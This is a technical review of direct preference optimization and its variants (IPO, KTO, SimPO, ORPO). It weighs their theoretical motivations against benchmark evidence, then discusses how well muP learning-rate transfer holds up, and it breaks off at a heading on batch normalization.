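Preference data are often unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three labellers will all choose it about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. When each answer appears in only one pair, DPO's loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows. A larger β makes the loss flatten sooner but doesn't change the policy that training approaches. In a toy problem with three answers and one label for each pair, DPO moved all the probability to the top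 answer at every value of β tested.

RLHF has the same flaw in theory. In practice, its reward model usually underfits, partly because developers regularize it, and this underfitting keeps the reward gaps finite. DPO drops the reward model because its derivation treats it as redundant, but this also removes a safeguard that the derivation doesn't account for.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the problem to the way the objective values a win. They considered objectives of the form

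E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution that produced the data, and τ does the job of β. If Bradley-Terry holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to this function, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead, which can't exceed 1. The resulting loss is the average of

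(h − 1/(2τ))², with h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

So h is DPO's gap before multiplication by β, and IPO gives it a finite target. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, and going beyond it raises the loss. A gap of 5 is large, since it makes the preferred answer about 148 times as likely relative to the other as it was in the reference model. Two answers that started at 50% each would end at 99.3% and 0.7%. With τ = 1 the target is 0.5, and the same two answers would end at 62% and 38%, so the penalty strength τ now affects the result.

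IPO's target is the same for every pair, however good the reference model already was. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) proved in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under fairly mild conditions, no loss in a broad family including DPO and IPO can improve the model on prompts where it is weak without making it worse on prompts where it is already optimal. At the reference model h is zero, and with almost any preference data, moving away from the reference model lowers the loss. Suppose people prefer one of two answers 60% of the time, and the reference model already gives that answer 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, DPO's best policy gives it about 99% of the time.

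Whether this is a defect depends on what the policy should do. Hu and colleagues hold that an ideal policy reflects people's preferences in proportion. The RLHF objective favours the more popular answer and would also end at 99%. Their theorem is therefore mainly a criticism of that objective, which DPO inherited unchanged.

### Preferences that no scores can fit

Bradley-Terry can also fail when no preference is unanimous. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 90% of the time, because the two score gaps add up. If they actually prefer A to C 75% of the time, no set of scores fits all three figures, even though the preferences consistently rank A above B and B above C. The best-fitting scores give about 68%, 68% and 82% for the three pairs.

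Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this misfit by adding the log-odds around a triangle of answers. With f for the log-odds of a preference, Bradley-Terry requires

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0.

In the example, the sum is about 1.1. They call the average square of this sum the triangle-curl and prove that it is zero exactly when some set of scores fits the preferences. The extra loss that DPO can't avoid is at most a term for limited model capacity plus a term for triangle-curl. A larger network can shrink the capacity term but not the triangle-curl term. If the preferences and scores are bounded, this loss also has a lower limit, which rises with the triangle-curl.

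This is a useful warning against expecting scale to fix everything, but it doesn't show how much damage the misfit does. In the example, the fitted scores still rank all three answers correctly.

### Why the preferred answer can become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely. If the preferred answer goes from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.1%, the loss improves, and 14.9 percentage points of probability move to answers outside the pair. Several groups had noticed such declines by 2024, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues named them likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

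Earlier work attributed the drop in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or tokens, or the fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested the simplest case, a single prompt with one-token answers, and the preferred token's probability still fell by at least 0.21 in every setting. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of it went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. Results were similar when they skipped the earlier fine-tuning or used IPO's loss, so IPO's fix doesn't solve this problem.

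Their explanation starts from how a model chooses a token. It summarizes the text so far in a hidden vector h and scores each token z by the inner product of h with that token's own vector, W_z. A step of DPO moves h in the direction W_{preferred} − W_{rejected}, which changes the score of every token z in proportion to

⟨W_z, W_{preferred} − W_{rejected}⟩.

Suppose these vectors have one coordinate, measuring negation, with values of 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". The value for "No" minus the value for "Never" is −1, so training lowers h. Each one-unit drop in h lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so "No" rises relative to "Never" as intended, but the score of "Yes" also rises by 1.

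For longer answers, they derived a measure of similarity, the CHES score:

⟨a, b⟩ − ‖a‖²,

where a is the sum of the hidden vectors along the preferred answer and b the sum along the rejected one. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as freely adjustable and sets some coefficients to 1, so it needed a test. They grouped pairs from a public dataset, UltraFeedback, by score and trained models on each group separately. The higher the score, the more the preferred answers lost probability, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained it. Edit distance, an earlier suggestion, didn't predict the losses. This is strong support for the theory, which had singled out the harmful pairs before anyone trained on them.

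Displacement can cause serious problems in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers in the pair were refusals, and training the model to prefer one refusal over a similar one shifted probability toward compliance. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall and raised refusals more than the common remedy of adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers. The result comes from small models and one set of unsafe prompts, and displacement is probably often harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well.

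A rival explanation for the preferred answer's falling probability is the size of the gradients. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, point out that when the rejected answer is a tenth as likely as the preferred one, the loss is ten times as steep in the rejected answer's probability as in the preferred one's. On this account, the rejected answer's probability falls quickly and pulls down that of the preferred answer, which often shares some of its tokens. But the loss is equally steep in the two log-probabilities, so the imbalance alone can't explain why the preferred answer becomes less likely. The shared tokens must account for much of the fall, which makes this explanation close to the one based on similarity.

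### Answers outside the data

DPO's loss doesn't specify where the lost probability should go. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate this for IPO with three answers that the reference model considers equally likely, when the data compare only two of them. Suppose the loss is lowest when the first is twice as likely as the second. Probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40% satisfy this, and so do 2%, 1% and 97%. The same holds for DPO, whose loss also depends only on the ratio. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.04 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. RLHF would penalize the second case more because it measures KL on answers that the model generates during training, whereas DPO uses only the answers in the dataset.

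Which of these equally good solutions a model reaches depends on how training proceeds. In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified model in which training can change each answer's score without affecting the others. Their formula implies that a step on one pair makes unseen answers more likely whenever the rejected answer is more likely than the preferred one. If the rejected answer starts at 30% and the preferred one at 10%, and one step lowers the first score by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, the unseen answers' combined probability rises from 60% to about 61%. Training on a single pair always raises the preferred answer's probability in this simplified model, so the analysis can explain why unseen answers gain probability but not likelihood displacement.

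Theorists describe the missing data with a coverage coefficient,

E_π[π(y|x)/μ(y|x)],

where μ is the distribution that produced the data. It is large when a policy often gives answers that the data rarely contain. According to a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Song and colleagues proved that methods such as DPO and IPO need good coverage of every policy under consideration, while reinforcement learning on fresh answers needs it only for the best policy.

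Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy near its data. If the reference model gives an answer once in a million times and the new policy gives it 1% of the time, that answer adds only about 0.09 to the KL divergence. It adds about 50 to the chi-squared divergence, defined here as half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference model.

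Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, penalizes both divergences. Repeating DPO's derivation with this penalty replaces log(π/π_ref) in the loss by

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref),

which takes one line of code. They proved that, given enough data, the result competes with any policy that the data cover well and is never much worse than the reference model. They also showed that adding an imitation term to DPO gives no such guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, which is unrealistic for language models. That doesn't contradict the safety experiment, where such a term did help, because a method can work on one task without a general guarantee.

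The new guarantee still assumes Bradley-Terry preferences. The loss still depends only on a difference between two answers, so it allows both answers' probabilities to fall.

### Variants with other origins

IPO and chi-squared preference optimization both began with an assumption in DPO's derivation that their designers thought would fail. KTO is also principled, but its theory is about human judgment and wasn't designed to repair a particular step in DPO. *KTO* (2024) bases the method on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The method needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, rather than pairs of answers. Its loss compares β log(π/π_ref) with a reference point based on the average KL divergence, and it can weight bad answers more heavily than good ones, much as people weight losses more heavily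 than gains.

SimPO came mainly from practical aims. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, wanted to save the memory and computation that a reference model needs, and to train on the quantity that guides text generation, which is roughly the average log-probability per token. They found that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs. This is compatible with DPO's theory, which concerns changes relative to the reference model. If the rejected answer starts out 100 times as likely and ends up 10 times as likely, DPO has moved the pair in the right direction. SimPO's loss is the average of

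−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is a target margin. Dividing by length removes a bias toward long, poor answers that appeared without it.

Removing the reference model also removes the KL penalty from which DPO's loss was derived. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models, and report that the KL divergence stayed low in practice. The margin γ resembles IPO's target, but SimPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows past γ, whereas IPO's loss rises once the gap passes its target. So γ doesn't stop the gap from growing without limit when one answer always wins. Xiao and colleagues found that the likelihood of the preferred answers falls under SimPO as well.

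ORPO also needs no reference model. It combines the initial fine-tuning and the preference training into one stage by adding a term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss that compares the odds of the preferred and rejected answers. Its main attraction is that training is shorter and takes less compute.

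## Do DPO variants with better theory get better results?

In published tests, IPO and KTO rarely beat both DPO and the more pragmatic SimPO, despite having better theory. Tuned DPO usually performs about as well as its successors, though some evidence suggests that IPO limits drift from the reference model, as its theory predicts.

### What the variants' own papers report

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 questions against GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for answer length. Before preference training, the base models had only been trained to imitate demonstrations, while the instruct models were already their developers' finished chat models.

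| Model | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 | 20.3 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 | 35.6 | 33.1 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct, better labels | 48.2 | 46.8 | 34.1 | 53.7 |

SimPO won in every row, and IPO and KTO lost to DPO in every row. The win rates have a standard deviation of roughly one point, so the choice of questions can't explain SimPO's lead. But that figure leaves out variation between training runs. The search for good settings was also uneven. Meng and colleagues tried four learning rates for every method, but three values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO, so a full search would cover 12 settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO.

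The ranking also depends on the benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the same training lowered Llama 3 Instruct's accuracy from 69% to 65% with ORPO, 58% with IPO, 51% with SimPO and 50% with DPO. Ranking the methods by maths accuracy would almost reverse their order. Data can matter more than the method. DPO with labels from a stronger reward model scored higher than SimPO with the original labels.

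Later papers add less independent evidence than you might expect from how many there are. Xiao and colleagues report that their method, SimPER, beats DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, but their scores for those four methods are identical to the SimPO paper's in all four of its settings. Hu and colleagues found that their method, EXPO, beat DPO and IPO. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which replaces SimPO's two hard-to-set parameters with one, also reports superior performance. But a new method nearly always wins in the paper that introduces it, and Meng and colleagues found that many earlier variants had no advantage over tuned DPO.

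### Twenty methods in one program

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs, all done with the same program so that preference methods differed only in their loss. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on pairs of their own answers to GSM8K's training problems. The largest experiment compared DPO with 19 variants on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using five seeds per method. The table shows selected results.

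| Method | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. With 19 tests and the usual threshold of 0.05, about one variant would pass by luck. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and gives 0.0026. Only SimPO passed, and it was worse than DPO. Li concluded that none of the variants significantly improves on DPO and that people can safely use the original.

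That conclusion is too strong, because a variant can fail this test and still be better. Li's figures give a 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead of about 1.3 to 6.9 points without the correction and about −2 to +10 with it. The corrected interval is compatible with both no gain and a very large one. A variant whose scores varied between seeds as much as DPO's would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point lead, which can't be right if a 4.1-point lead fails the test.

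Which variants pass also depends on the choice of correction. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. With a limit of 5%, SimPO is still the only variant that passes. With a limit of 10%, ORPO, DPOP and AlphaPO also pass.

A bug makes the p-values harder to interpret. The program used the same order of training data for every seed, and 12 of the 20 methods ended all five runs with exactly the same loss. The accuracies in Li's results still vary between seeds for all 20 methods, and it is unclear why. Li later fixed the bug and retrained five methods with three seeds each. Every IPO run (52.0% to 52.5%) then beat every DPO run (48.2% to 49.6%). Three seeds are few, but this is a cleaner comparison than the larger one. The 3.2-point gap is hard to reconcile with Li's estimate that the choice of loss makes a difference of about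 1 point.

Li's settings probably explain much of SimPO's poor result. Li used a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, while Meng and colleagues used a β of 2 or 2.5 in their main tests. SimPO trains the model toward a gap of γ/β between the preferred and rejected answers' average log-probabilities per token. Li's target gap was 5, which makes the preferred answer's typical token about 148 times as likely as the rejected one's. Meng and colleagues' target for the Mistral base model was 0.8, or about 2.2 times as likely. Li's only significant result is therefore weak evidence against SimPO as its designers use it.

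### Rankings that change with model size

Li also compared a smaller group of methods at several model sizes. The scores at 1.5 billion parameters come from the runs after the bug fix. Most scores count an answer only if it is in the required format, but the last column uses a looser rule for finding the answer in the text.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, looser rule |
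|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 | |
| Imitation only | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 7 billion parameters, SimPO rose to first place from last at the two smaller sizes, while imitation fell to last from first at 1.5 billion. Li attributes the reversal to scale and warns that small experiments don't predict which method will win on a larger model. The warning is sensible, but much of this reversal comes from answer format, as Li partly acknowledges. Under the looser rule, DPO is first at 7 billion and SimPO is fourth.

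The training method also differs between the columns. Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but trained the largest with LoRA, which updates only small added matrices. To check whether this mattered, Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model both ways and found little difference. But scores at that size mostly reflected formatting, since the untrained model got 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the looser one. The check also can't rule out an effect of LoRA at 7 billion parameters, where Li had no full training runs to compare.

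*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) suggests another explanation for unstable rankings. In dense searches over DPO's settings, the best learning rate varied with model size, and settings that suited one dataset didn't transfer to another. Li used the same learning rate for every method at every size, so a method's rank could change between sizes because that rate suited it at one size and not at another.

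The gaps between methods nearly vanished on other tasks. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods, including one based on reinforcement learning, spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. A simpler explanation is that training on GSM8K hardly affected performance on other tasks, so the methods scored about the same there. Every trained model's average on three general reasoning benchmarks stayed within 0.3 points of the untrained model's. SimPO, whose settings are doubtful, also accounts for more than half of the spread on GSM8K.

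### Comparisons with more tuning

Li ran every method with fixed settings, so tuning might have shown that some are better than others. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight methods, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They used Llama and Mistral models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on summarization and general instructions, and checked the results on maths with Qwen models of up to 14 billion. They also moved ORPO's imitation term into a separate earlier stage so that all the methods had the same pipeline. After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. This is stronger evidence than Li's because it covers more tasks and model families and tunes each method.

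Gorbatovski and colleagues found that quality depended more on whether a loss was pairwise or pointwise than on its formula for the scores. Pairwise losses, which include those of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend on the difference between the two answers' scores. Pointwise losses raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's separately. The researchers attribute the effect to biases tied to particular prompts. A bias that raises both answers' scores equally cancels out of a pairwise loss, just as the normalizing constant cancels in DPO's derivation. DPO's theory deserves some credit for a loss with this property, but SimPO's loss has it too, without the rest of DPO's derivation.

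*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) tested fewer methods on maths. It trained Falcon2-11B on reasoning steps from GSM8K, with rejected steps made by randomly changing digits in the correct ones. With each method tuned separately, DPO reached 58.9%, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO 54.6%. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points because there were only 1,319 test problems, so DPO's lead over IPO is uncertain. ORPO beat DPO in Li's comparison but lost to it here, which is a reason to give neither result much weight.

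Lahlou and colleagues cite a benchmark study by Saeidi and colleagues that also found that DPO outperformed its variants on a range of tasks. Li objects that this study did not repeat runs with different random seeds. Spangher and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2025, with 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs, but Li points out that it covered only one model size and so could not show whether the rankings change with scale.

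There is a simple mathematical reason to expect DPO and IPO to behave alike at first. Both losses are averages of some function g(h), where h measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does. Training starts at the reference model, so h is 0 for every pair and the gradient is

g′(0) · E[∇h].

The two methods' different values of g′(0) change the gradient's size but not its direction. Adam's updates depend little on that size, so the first updates are nearly the same. The methods differ noticeably only once the gaps have grown enough for the shape of g to matter. SimPO's division by answer length, by contrast, changes the gradient's direction from the first step. When Meng and colleagues removed this division, SimPO's score on the Mistral base model fell from 21.5 to 11.9, while removing the margin γ lowered it only to 16.8.

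Li compares the disappointing record of DPO variants with a 2018 study by Lucic and colleagues of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Researchers had proposed many new losses for GANs, and by Li's account most did no better than the original under controlled conditions. The parallel is reasonable, especially for the tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues. But some new methods keep their lead under careful testing, as Muon and SOAP did over well-tuned AdamW. A likelier lesson is that changing the shape of a loss rarely brings large gains when the data are the same and the starting direction is nearly the same.

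### Is reinforcement learning better than DPO?

The theory of data coverage gives a reason to expect more from reinforcement learning than from a new DPO loss, because training on fresh answers requires less coverage from the original data. Hu and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that fresh answers often give better results, including a 2024 comparison of DPO and PPO by Xu and colleagues. Another 2024 study, by Ivison and colleagues, separated the effects of data, training procedure and loss. Li notes that the Xu and Ivison studies each compared only two or three algorithms.

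Li's own experiments tested a version of GRPO but not PPO. The GRPO version scored 58.0% on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, 8.9 points above DPO. At 0.5 billion, it took 46 times as long to train as DPO and scored slightly lower, perhaps because such a small model produces too few correct answers to learn from. Training on fresh answers can't fully explain the result at 1.5 billion, since simple imitation of correct solutions also beat DPO there, by 5.3 points.

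Other results in the same experiment cast doubt on how well the program handled reinforcement learning. Li's version of CISPO scored 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, far below the untrained model, and clipped most of its ratios. Khatri and colleagues trained stably with CISPO for 100,000 GPU-hours, so the fault is more likely in Li's code or settings than in the method.

### Keeping the preferred answer likely

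Theorists had warned that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, and variants that counteract this have done well on some maths tests. ORPO and DPOP, the top two variants in Li's comparison, both add a term that helps keep the preferred answer likely. In the SimPO paper, the four methods that train the model to imitate the preferred answer as well as favour it over the rejected one kept Llama 3 Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K between 65% and 67%, compared with 50% for DPO.

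Meng and colleagues also tried repairing the defect directly, and whether this helped depended on the task. Adding an imitation term to SimPO, with the better labels, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 41.4%. This trade-off is plausible because a small change to a correct maths solution usually makes it wrong, so moving probability to similar answers hurts accuracy. A chat question has many good answers, so the same shift does less harm.

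Imitation may explain all of ORPO's lead in Li's comparison, since training on imitation alone scored 54.4%. The result from Lahlou and colleagues is harder to explain this way. Their preferred and rejected steps differed only in digits, which should make displacement likely, yet DPO improved on its starting model by 3.5 points and beat ORPO.

### Did IPO fix the problem it was designed for?

IPO is the fairest test of theory among the variants, because its designers identified a specific failure of DPO and the conditions under which it occurs. Hu and colleagues proved that when every pair has a single label, DPO approaches a policy that doesn't depend on the reference model, while IPO approaches one that does. They also note that the original IPO paper didn't test the method on real data.

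In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Under all three losses, quality first rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. When the penalty for moving away was weak, the models did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

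IPO did better in the way its theory predicts. It generally ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β and lost less quality from overtraining, and the largest model hardly declined at all. The KL divergences aren't strictly comparable, though, because β enters the two losses differently and the same value may not impose the same penalty. The prediction about DPO was too strong for real training. A larger β kept the model closer to the reference model in these experiments, although in theory β shouldn't affect where DPO ends up when each pair has one label. Hu and colleagues attribute such effects to implicit constraints, such as stopping early, that the theory leaves out.

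Most benchmarks measure how good a method's answers are at its best setting, and less drift doesn't necessarily improve those answers. The SimPO paper's preference data had one labelled pair per prompt, which is the condition IPO's theory addresses, yet IPO lost to DPO in every row. Meng and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data and reported each method's best result after tuning. Both choices help DPO avoid the region where IPO's protection matters. Results on GSM8K are mixed. IPO beat DPO by 3.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters in Li's corrected runs, but lost by 2.5 points at 7 billion and by the same margin in Lahlou and colleagues' tests.

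Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither a lower loss nor greater accuracy at ranking the pairs was associated with better summaries under any of the three losses. This is a broader problem for anyone who hopes to improve results by improving the loss, and it means developers can't use the training loss to decide when to stop. If they can judge the quality of the answers themselves, they can stop DPO near its peak, so they gain little from IPO. IPO's protection is more useful when they have no good way to measure quality, because they are then more likely to train for too long.

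## Which kinds of theoretical grounding have predicted robustness?

IPO's theory seems to have been right about drift, but reducing drift didn't improve the answers. The other cases are similar, in that theorists have done best when they predicted something narrow and measurable, such as how a setting should change with a network's width, and worst when they expected better training in general. Maximal update parameterization is probably the most useful prediction from the theory of wide networks, while batch normalization has been hugely successful even though its original justification failed.

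### A rule for widening a network

The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one, and tuning it again on the large model takes too much computation. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived the maximal update parameterization, or μP, by requiring every layer's outputs to change by a similar amount at each training step, however wide the network is. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extended μP to Adam and argued that settings tuned on a narrow model should then work on a wide one.

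Take a hidden layer with n inputs, where each output is

y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j.

At the start the weights have random signs, so the terms mostly cancel, and a variance of 1/n keeps the output at about the same size for any n. Adam's updates don't cancel in this way. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, and the gradient of W_ij is proportional to x_j, so the changes tend to line up with the inputs and push the output in one direction. The total change is about ηn. To keep it constant, the learning rate has to follow

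η ∝ 1/n.

With a learning rate η of 0.001 and inputs of about 1, one step changes an output by about 0.26 at a width of 256 and by about 4.1 at a width of 4,096. Dividing the learning rate by 16 reduces the change at the larger width to about 0.26.

The embedding layer looks up a vector for each token and doesn't add up n terms, so its learning rate should stay the same at every width. A single global rate therefore can't suit both the embeddings and the hidden layers. In a wide model, a rate low enough for the hidden layers is so low that the embeddings hardly learn.

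In the ordinary setup, the best learning rate does not transfer from narrow models to wide ones. When Yang and colleagues widened a small image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, its best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten. Under μP it stayed the same. They then used μP to choose settings for a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters. They ran a random search on a version with about 40 million parameters, made by reducing the width from 4,096 to 256, and copied the best settings to the full model. The search took 7% as much computation as training the full model. The full model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well on benchmarks as a GPT-3 model twice its size.

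Two unplanned differences weaken the comparison. The rerun used a different type of attention by mistake, and the μP model kept diverging until Yang and colleagues switched it from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers. Either could explain part of the gap. Yang and colleagues also never tuned the large model directly, so the experiment shows that the copied settings were good but not that they were the best.

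### What makes the learning rate transfer?

The 1/n rule assumes that updates stay aligned with the inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this alignment while training language models and found that the assumption held only briefly. According to the theory, an update of a given relative size should change a layer's outputs more in a wider network, by a factor that grows as √n, but this dependence on width soon disappeared during training.

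Batch size is one reason. A token's own contribution to an update aligns with its input, but the contributions of the other tokens in the batch act as noise. If their gradients were unrelated, the noise would be about √(B/n) times as large as the token's own contribution, where B is the number of tokens in the batch and n is the width. With a million tokens and a width of 2,048, the noise would be about 23 times as large. The theory covers the opposite limit, where the width is far larger than the batch.

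Kosson and colleagues concluded that weight decay keeps the updates comparable across widths for most of training. Under AdamW, the weights settle at a size where decay balances the updates, and the relative size of an update is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. When a network becomes m times wider, μP divides η by m. Several groups had found that the learning rate transfers well only if λ is also multiplied by m. This leaves ηλ unchanged, which eventually cancels the effect of μP's smaller η on the relative size of the updates. Keeping λ fixed, which follows the theory more literally, gave worse transfer in long runs.

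The remaining effect of μP's reduction is a gentler start, much like the warmup developers already use, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. When Kosson and colleagues removed μP's scaling and added a steeper, exponential warmup, the learning rate transferred well again, though training was less stable at high rates. Lengthening the usual linear warmup wasn't enough.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, traced the benefit to a different part of μP. Their standard setup differed from μP in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations on models with up to about a billion parameters. Correcting the embedding layer's learning rate alone made the standard setup transfer about as well as μP. The most stable setups transferred well without any weight decay, and adding weight decay didn't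 fix the unstable ones. They ran each configuration with only one random seed.

These two studies conflict less than they seem to. In their standard setup, Kalra and Barkeshli divided the learning rate by the width, so they included the hidden-layer rule that Kosson and colleagues had questioned. They also kept ηλ constant, as Kosson and colleagues recommend. The embedding result supports the original theory, because Yang and colleagues had warned in 2022 that a low global rate would leave the embeddings of wide models untrained.

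Researchers can measure alignment during training, so they can also correct assumptions about it. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) replaces the assumption of full alignment with a weaker one that fits the measurements, which gives η ∝ n^{−3/4}, where η is the learning rate and n is the network's width. Making a network 16 times wider then lowers the learning rate by a factor of 8 instead of 16, and the paper reports that the best rate transferred perfectly across widths.

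### Where transfer stops

The derivation of μP covers only changes in width, and μP tends to fail when depth or training length changes. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that settings transferred well to wider image models but not to a much deeper one. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that longer training runs need a lower peak learning rate even under μP.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, worked around the second limit by using μP for width and a fitted line for training length. In their mixture-of-experts models trained with Muon, the best learning rate stayed the same from 0.6 to 31 billion parameters under μP but shifted without it. They then used the predicted rate to train a 155-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Training was stable, but a second run at another rate would have been too expensive, so nobody knows how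 close the predicted rate was to the best one.

A purely fitted rule did better than μP in Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*. Their formula for the best rate is proportional to

N^{−0.22} D^{−0.35},

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so doubling the data lowers the rate by 22%. On a model with 4 billion parameters, it beat μP by 1.3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 2.2 points on a Chinese equivalent. It also won at 12 billion. Their version of μP included extra rules for depth and training length that are not part of the original theory, and those rules may be to blame.

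Their other findings are harder to dismiss. Separate learning rates for the embeddings and other parts of the network brought almost no gain, which is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result. Yang and colleagues had seen the values inside a standard network blow up as width increased, but that didn't happen here. Modern models contain a layer called QK-norm, which normalizes the vectors that attention compares, and the values did blow up when Zhou and colleagues left this layer out of the calculation. Adding QK-norm to the architecture had therefore removed part of the problem that μP was meant to solve.

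μP's theory also doesn't establish that tuning a small model saves computation. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved for linear networks that the best rate settles down as width grows, but it could settle very slowly. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how fast it has to be. Suppose the best achievable loss approaches its limit as n^{−α} and the best setting approaches its limit as n^{−β}. Near the optimum, the extra loss from a wrong setting is proportional to the square of the error, so copying a setting from width n adds a loss of about n^{−2β}. Transfer is more efficient than direct tuning only if β > α/2. On one artificial task under μP, the best rate jumped abruptly at a width of 8,192, so smaller models would have given the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues had conceded that they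 couldn't explain why useful transfer happens at all.

Kosson and colleagues note that many developers of open models have used some form of μP. But *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas and colleagues, 2025) still describes tuning a single global learning rate at each model size as the dominant practice.

### Batch normalization outlasted its explanation

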